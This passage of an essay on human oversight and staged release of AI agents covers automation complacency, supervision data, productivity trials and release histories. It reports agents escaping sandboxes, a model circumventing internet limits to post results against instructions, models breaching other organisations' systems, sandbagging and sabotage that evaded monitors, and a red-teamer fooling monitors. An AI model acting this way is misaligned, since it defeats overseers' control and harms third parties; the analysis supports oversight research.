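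uncaught mistakes = mistakes × (1 − share the supervisor catches)

The figures in the table are invented to show how the two can interact.

| Mistakes per 1,000 tasks | Share caught | Uncaught mistakes per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 |
| 20 | 70% | 6 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

Here, a tenfold improvement from 100 mistakes to 10 makes the combined result worse. Only the last system is safer than the first, and it is safe enough to work without a supervisor. Nobody knows the shape of this curve for most systems, but the 1993 experiment suggests that the loss of attention can be large. Participants missed 18% of failures in one condition and 67% in the other. If an improvement caused the same loss of attention, the system would have to fail 3.7 times less often to keep the number of missed failures constant.

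The mistakes that remain may also be harder to find. As writing assistants improve, they stop making spelling mistakes long before they stop inventing facts, and readers see fewer signs that something is wrong when the text is fluent. An organization that expands an agent's freedom in stages should therefore measure uncaught mistakes at each stage, because a falling error rate does not guarantee that fewer mistakes go uncaught.

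### How people supervise a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands. By default it asks for approval before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

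Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Anthropic concludes that users go from approving every action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

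This explanation is reasonable, since people who approve each step have little need to interrupt, but it does not mean that experienced users check more. In a turn with ten actions, someone who approves each one makes ten decisions, while someone who relies on interruptions steps in about once every 11 turns. The data also do not show whether interruptions came at the right moments or how many mistakes users missed, so they cannot establish that trust was well calibrated.

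The figures might also rise with experience for other reasons. People who found the agent unreliable probably stopped using it before their 750th session. Anthropic adds that some users may simply be changing a default setting they dislike, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more corrections. Nearly all the sessions involved programming, where users can run the code to see whether it works. Lawyers and doctors cannot check an agent's work so easily.

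Better evidence that trust followed performance comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded, so the success rate is not an independent measure.

Among Anthropic's other customers, people were less involved in more complex tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the individual actions that agents took through its programming interface for the simplest tasks, compared with 67% for complex ones. Checking every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible.

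Anthropic thinks that users give its agents less freedom than they could handle. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. The model's time horizon at 80% success is also much shorter, so users who supervise such an agent closely may be judging it correctly.

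The longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. The steady growth also suggests that people may give a model more freedom only gradually, even when it improves suddenly. That lag would delay the benefits of a better model and protect people from a worse one, but only where a person still decides how much freedom to give.

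### Did AI make programmers faster?

People can also be wrong about whether a tool helps them at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. The participants worked on large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

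The programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Economists and machine-learning specialists who had not taken part predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their predictions correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* gives five likely reasons for the slowdown, including the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work.

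One possible reason they did not notice is that they did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Using AI may also have felt easier, as some of them said, and people can mistake less effort for less time. Experience did not correct the error, at least within the 30 to 50 hours that some of them spent with Cursor.

The trial is weak evidence about current tools, which are far better. It also had few participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Its more lasting result is the gap of almost 40 percentage points between the effect the programmers believed the tools had and the measured effect.

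Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced working time by 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part before (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new participants (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without it. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. Task times are also hard to measure when people use several agents at once. Wide reliance on AI therefore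 makes it harder to test whether that reliance is justified, because researchers need participants who are willing to work without AI.

A survey avoids this problem but brings back the first one. In May 2026, METR (2026) published answers from 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. This difference could arise if AI leads people to do more quick but less important tasks, such as polishing a chart that nobody needs.

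METR gives several reasons why even the lower figures may be too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, instead of relying on employees' judgments of their own speed.

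### Remedies that researchers have tested

Short periods of manual work can restore attention. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which participants took over the automated monitoring task for ten minutes and afterwards noticed substantially more automation failures than participants who left it automated throughout. Showing people failures during training also helps. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, taught people to run a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Those who saw the aid make mistakes in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

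Reminders work less well because people learn how to satisfy them. IIHS reported in 2024 that 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month received 3,858 attention warnings over about 12,000 miles. They soon learned to respond before a warning escalated, but IIHS cautioned that this did not necessarily make them more attentive drivers.

A system can also show how confident it is. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 flight instructors flew a simulator with a decision aid that advised them how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Those who saw continuous updates of the aid's confidence were more likely to reverse a wrong response and stalled the aircraft less often.

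Showing people a model's confidence helps less if they have no information that the model lacks. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to guess strangers' incomes with the help of an AI model. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more often when confidence was high and less often when it was low. But their final answers were no more accurate, because they could rarely do better than the model even when its confidence was low. Showing confidence would also mislead users further if the model reported high confidence in wrong answers.

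Information about past errors has mixed effects on trust. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people trusted a model more when told it was more accurate. The effect shrank once they had seen the model's results, even though a few cases are weaker evidence than a large test. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, found that people who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, whether or not that trust was warranted.

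In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had some of their 199 participants decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. All three methods made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations than simply showing them the AI's answer with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that competes for users has a reason to leave them out.

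## Staged release of AI models and agents

Users will miss some of a system's mistakes, so developers also have to limit the harm they cause. One way is to release a model in stages, as OpenAI first did in 2019. But a system can be dangerous before it has any customers, as Uber's test cars were.

### What a developer can stage

A developer can limit who uses a model, which abilities are available, which tools and permissions it has, and how long it works before a person reviews the result. A company might first let twenty employees use an agent that only reads invoices. It could then let the agent prepare payments, later send small ones, and eventually process a weekend's invoices unattended.

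A simple formula shows how these limits reduce the risk:

expected harm = runs × failure rate × share of failures not caught × average harm per uncaught failure

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices a month and gets 1% of them wrong, reviewers catch 80% of the errors, and each remaining error costs $500. The expected loss is $1,000 a month. If the company expands to 10,000 invoices and stops reviewing them, the loss rises to $50,000. Capping each payment at $50 would reduce the loss to at most $5,000. The cap limits the loss per payment even if the company has misjudged the failure rate, as long as software outside the agent's control enforces the cap.

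The formula is less useful against deliberate misuse, because an attacker will look for the most harmful thing a model can do. Developers therefore often restrict a model heavily for everyone except a few vetted users, who get a version with few restrictions.

Long unattended runs need their own limit. An agent with a 1% chance of doing something unauthorized in any given hour has about a 52% chance of doing so at least once in three days. The hourly risk may also rise during a run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

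### Autonomy levels for AI agents

Several groups have proposed autonomy levels for AI that resemble SAE International's levels for vehicles. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes six levels that describe the AI's role. Morris and colleagues hoped these would give people a common language for comparing AI models, as SAE's levels do for vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

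| Level | Vehicles (SAE International) | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | AI's role (Morris and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver does everything | No such level | No AI |
| 1 | System steers or brakes | Operator, who directs all the work | Tool for routine subtasks |
| 2 | System steers and brakes, driver watches | Collaborator, who shares the work | Consultant, when a person asks |
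| 3 | System drives, person takes over when alerted | Consultant, who gives feedback | Equal collaborator |
| 4 | System drives and handles failures in a limited domain | Approver, who resolves obstacles | Expert, who leads with human guidance |
| 5 | System drives wherever a typical driver could | Observer, who can only watch or switch it off | Fully autonomous agent |

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with the example of a user who asks an agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. The agent has the same model and tools at every level. At Level 1, the user plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports. At Level 2, they divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At Level 3, the agent does the research but asks which literature to explore further. At Level 4, it asks only for things like passwords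 or approval of the report's format. At Level 5, it delivers the finished report without consulting anyone.

The example supports their main claim that autonomy is a design decision and does not follow automatically from capability. Morris and colleagues partly agree. They think better models make higher levels of autonomy possible, but that the highest possible level is not always the right one. They note that people may want a Level 0 car for teaching a new driver even when Level 5 cars are widely available.

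The same level number means different things on different scales. Feng and colleagues' Level 4 agent, which works alone until it needs a person, is most like a Level 3 car. A Level 4 car must reach safety unaided, a rule that would be hard to apply to many agents. A car can stop on the shoulder, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in a worse state than before.

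Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. To determine the level, evaluators would first let the agent work alone, then add human help until it reached a chosen success rate.

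That procedure measures how much help an agent needs, but the levels describe how much human involvement its designers built in. An agent that asks before every purchase might pass all the tests without help and be rated Level 5. A certificate also cannot guarantee that users pay attention. Feng and colleagues point out that a Level 4 agent may be about as risky as a Level 5 one if a user can enable a risky action with a simple approval.

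The levels are still useful for deciding how much control an agent requires. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) applies Feng and colleagues' scale to agents that companies build for their own use, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

Waymo can describe its cars' operating domain by streets, speeds and weather. An agent's domain depends on its tools, and one general tool, such as a web browser, lets it do much of what a person can do on a computer. A taxi might leave its permitted area by mistake, but an agent may search for a way out, and in 2026 several got out by finding flaws in the software that confined them.

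The number of agents can also grow much faster than a fleet of cars. Waymo needs vehicles and depots, while a developer with enough computing power can start thousands of copies of an agent within minutes. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of completing a pilot of 1,000 tasks without a failure. If it does a million tasks a day after a wide release, it will fail about 100 times daily. Agents may also work together in ways their developer did not intend. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes OpenAI security tests in which agents found a way to exchange information between environments that the company had tried to isolate.

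Better driving software still only drives, but a better language model may be able to do new kinds of task, and its predecessor's record can't show how it will perform them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when the company tested how well GPT-6 Astra could exploit 20 known software vulnerabilities, the model also discovered and exploited two unknown ones.

### GPT-2: four versions in nine months

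OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

OpenAI watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers, but it set no fixed test for moving to the next stage. It collected the researchers' results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter model's text at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. The last step therefore made the text only slightly more convincing. OpenAI had also found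 no strong evidence of misuse and had built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text.

The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI did not control how long it lasted. In August 2019, two Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Each stage was also irreversible, because OpenAI could not recall copies that people had downloaded. From 2020 it offered GPT-3 through its own servers, which let it monitor use and withdraw access.

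### Why release gradually?

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for gradual release because a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and adapt. He also thought that powerful AI would improve more slowly if it arrived early, because developers would have less spare computing power to scale it up suddenly.

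In its 2026 account of long-horizon models, OpenAI argues that a developer should start with limited, monitored use and be able to pause it, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. Under this approach, faults found at one stage become tests that the model has to pass before the next.

Altman's argument requires the public to see and use the systems, whereas the narrower argument requires only real users, who could all be OpenAI employees. A company could therefore learn a lot from gradual internal use while society learned nothing.

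### Claude Mythos Preview: defenders first

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general use because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling. Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a consortium including Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organizations, so they could secure their software.

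Anthropic announced no plan for a commercial release, but less than three months later it introduced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously considered existing safeguards insufficient. Fable 5 came with new safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. At the same time, a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

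The wider release thus depended on evidence that the safeguards worked, which a clean record among the first users could not have provided. Glasswing members had little reason to attack anyone, so their good behavior was almost no evidence of how the public would behave. Their work did show the value of a head start, since disclosures of serious vulnerabilities rose to several times the previous record. But finding a vulnerability protects people only once they install the fix, and many organizations take more than three months to install one.

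Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then revised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings. A developer that widens access because of a safeguard has to keep checking that the safeguard is running.

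### GPT-6 Astra: a few days between stages

OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

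Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organizations in a program called Daybreak Access, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI staged the model's most advanced cybersecurity features separately, giving them only to a small group of testers and planning to extend them to more defenders later.

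Before the release, OpenAI wanted evidence that its safeguards would protect against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model. In a test of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

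These are large improvements, but the first result means that about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch those requests, and it judged that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It published Astra's scores, but not the minimum scores that would have allowed a release.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Developers watch for bad behavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Astra can control this text better and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that it had told the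 model to do this, and that Astra otherwise broke fewer rules than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model has become better at hiding bad behavior.

OpenAI announced the second group of users the same day it admitted the first. A few days of use could reveal common faults and an overloaded service, but hardly any rare failures, so almost all the evidence for wide release had to come from earlier tests. Even this short delay annoyed customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Altman apologized for the staggered rollout and promised broader access soon.

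### Before the first public stage

An agent inside an AI company may have access to unreleased models, research code and even the systems that monitor it. If it misbehaves, it could do more damage there than at a customer's company, and outsiders may never hear about it.

OpenAI described one such case on 20 July 2026. It had built an internal model to work alone for very long periods. In May, it announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A small group of employees used the model under monitoring and saw failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

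In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to report its results only on the company's Slack, but the model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way around its internet restrictions, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already copied the method, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 later built on it, so taking the model offline could not undo the publication.

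OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer. The old safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence and can stop the work until the user checks it.

When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks. The replays are good evidence that OpenAI had fixed problems it knew about, but much weaker evidence about new problems, because they covered only a small set of known failures and a model does not always repeat its earlier behavior.

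A more serious incident that month began during cybersecurity evaluations rather than in internal deployment. Several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards gained internet access and entered other organizations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally. OpenAI discovered the incident about a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model* (2026). Models also reached the internet during tests by outside evaluators, in one case because OpenAI's testing partner had misconfigured its environment.

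OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and on reinforcement learning for its leading models, which it considered the riskiest activities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring did not cover all training and use of models with tools. A staged process that starts when employees first use a model therefore starts too late. For models as capable as Astra, training and testing need their own conditions and limits.

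OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone at the company may use them. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

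Outside researchers found gaps in an earlier version of this system. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one person to OpenAI for three weeks from 21 July. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that the system could monitor only 75% to 94% of internal activity by agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. The researchers also found ways agents could have avoided the system. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not checked the fixes.

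Monitoring at Anthropic had similar weaknesses. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR did not conclude that current models could do the same. The monitors would have detected the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they read a model's reasoning. That protection weakens if later models reveal less in their written reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra does.

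### Pauses and restarts

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the incident alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

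A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, although OpenAI says it found no easy route that would also have escaped its monitors.

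OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access and lets them practice research on stored copies of web pages. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that by late October the company had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

OpenAI also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had never exceeded its scope in OpenAI's published test, so a minor version update did not guarantee equally good behavior. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

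These decisions show that a developer can go back a stage even when it is expensive. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when the new safeguards were good enough, whereas California's regulator could suspend Cruise's permits against the company's wishes. The pauses were also short. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, even a complete two-week halt in progress would reduce that year's gain by about half a point.

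### Does gradual release help?

Gradual release has helped developers find faults. OpenAI discovered the long-horizon model's failures because a few employees used it for real work under monitoring. Public use can also produce evidence that a developer lacks. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's evidence was not enough to show that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in use for some time and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field of research. If that conclusion had been wrong, people would have found out only after the release.

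The evidence that gradual release lets society adapt is weaker. Software companies can fix a vulnerability in days, so even a short head start for defenders is useful. Schools, courts and most employers need years to change how they work, but the public stages of the 2026 releases lasted days or months. Those institutions get time to adapt only if progress between model generations is slow enough, however carefully a company introduces each model.

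Critics also object that public releases intensify competition. A successful product shows rivals what is possible and brings in money for the next model. Google announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, even though Google had been developing similar models for years. Keeping a model private does not remove this pressure, because a company can still use it to speed up its own research, and a published test score may be enough to encourage rivals. But privacy reduces the number of customers who will switch to whichever company releases a better model first.

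The same pressure tempts companies to move to the next release stage on a commercial schedule. Anthropic changed course on Mythos-class models within three months, which may have been for commercial reasons or because safeguards improved quickly. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that safety tests can override a planned date. Outsiders could judge such decisions better if companies published their conditions for advancing before they ran the tests.

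Public versions may also mislead people about the most advanced systems. METR found that Anthropic had three internal models better than any it had released, and the public versions of Claude and GPT-6 Astra restrict the abilities that worry their developers most. People can get used to a series of well-behaved products while the company works with a considerably more capable model. Gradual release prevents surprises only if the gap between internal and public models stays small, or if outsiders know how large it is.

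### Outside evaluators and a slower pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed this problem in his 12 September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three proposals: that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally.

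Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, he promised them access similar to that of employees. Elon Musk, of the rival developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown but, later in September, signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that includes outside auditors.

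Outside evaluation has wider support than slowing AI development, partly because many supporters think it can make AI safer without slowing it down. Evaluation alone would not give society more time. An evaluator can report that a model is dangerous or that progress has doubled in speed, but the company still decides how to respond unless the evaluator or a regulator has the power to stop a release.

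The value of such evaluations also depends on what the evaluators may publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR could say in it that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The summer pilot at OpenAI, which took place before Altman's promise, had stricter terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose what it had removed, though they expect future evaluations to be more transparent. Companies worry that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. That is a good reason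 to withhold technical details, but a much weaker reason to conceal how capable an internal model is or whether it passed its safety tests.
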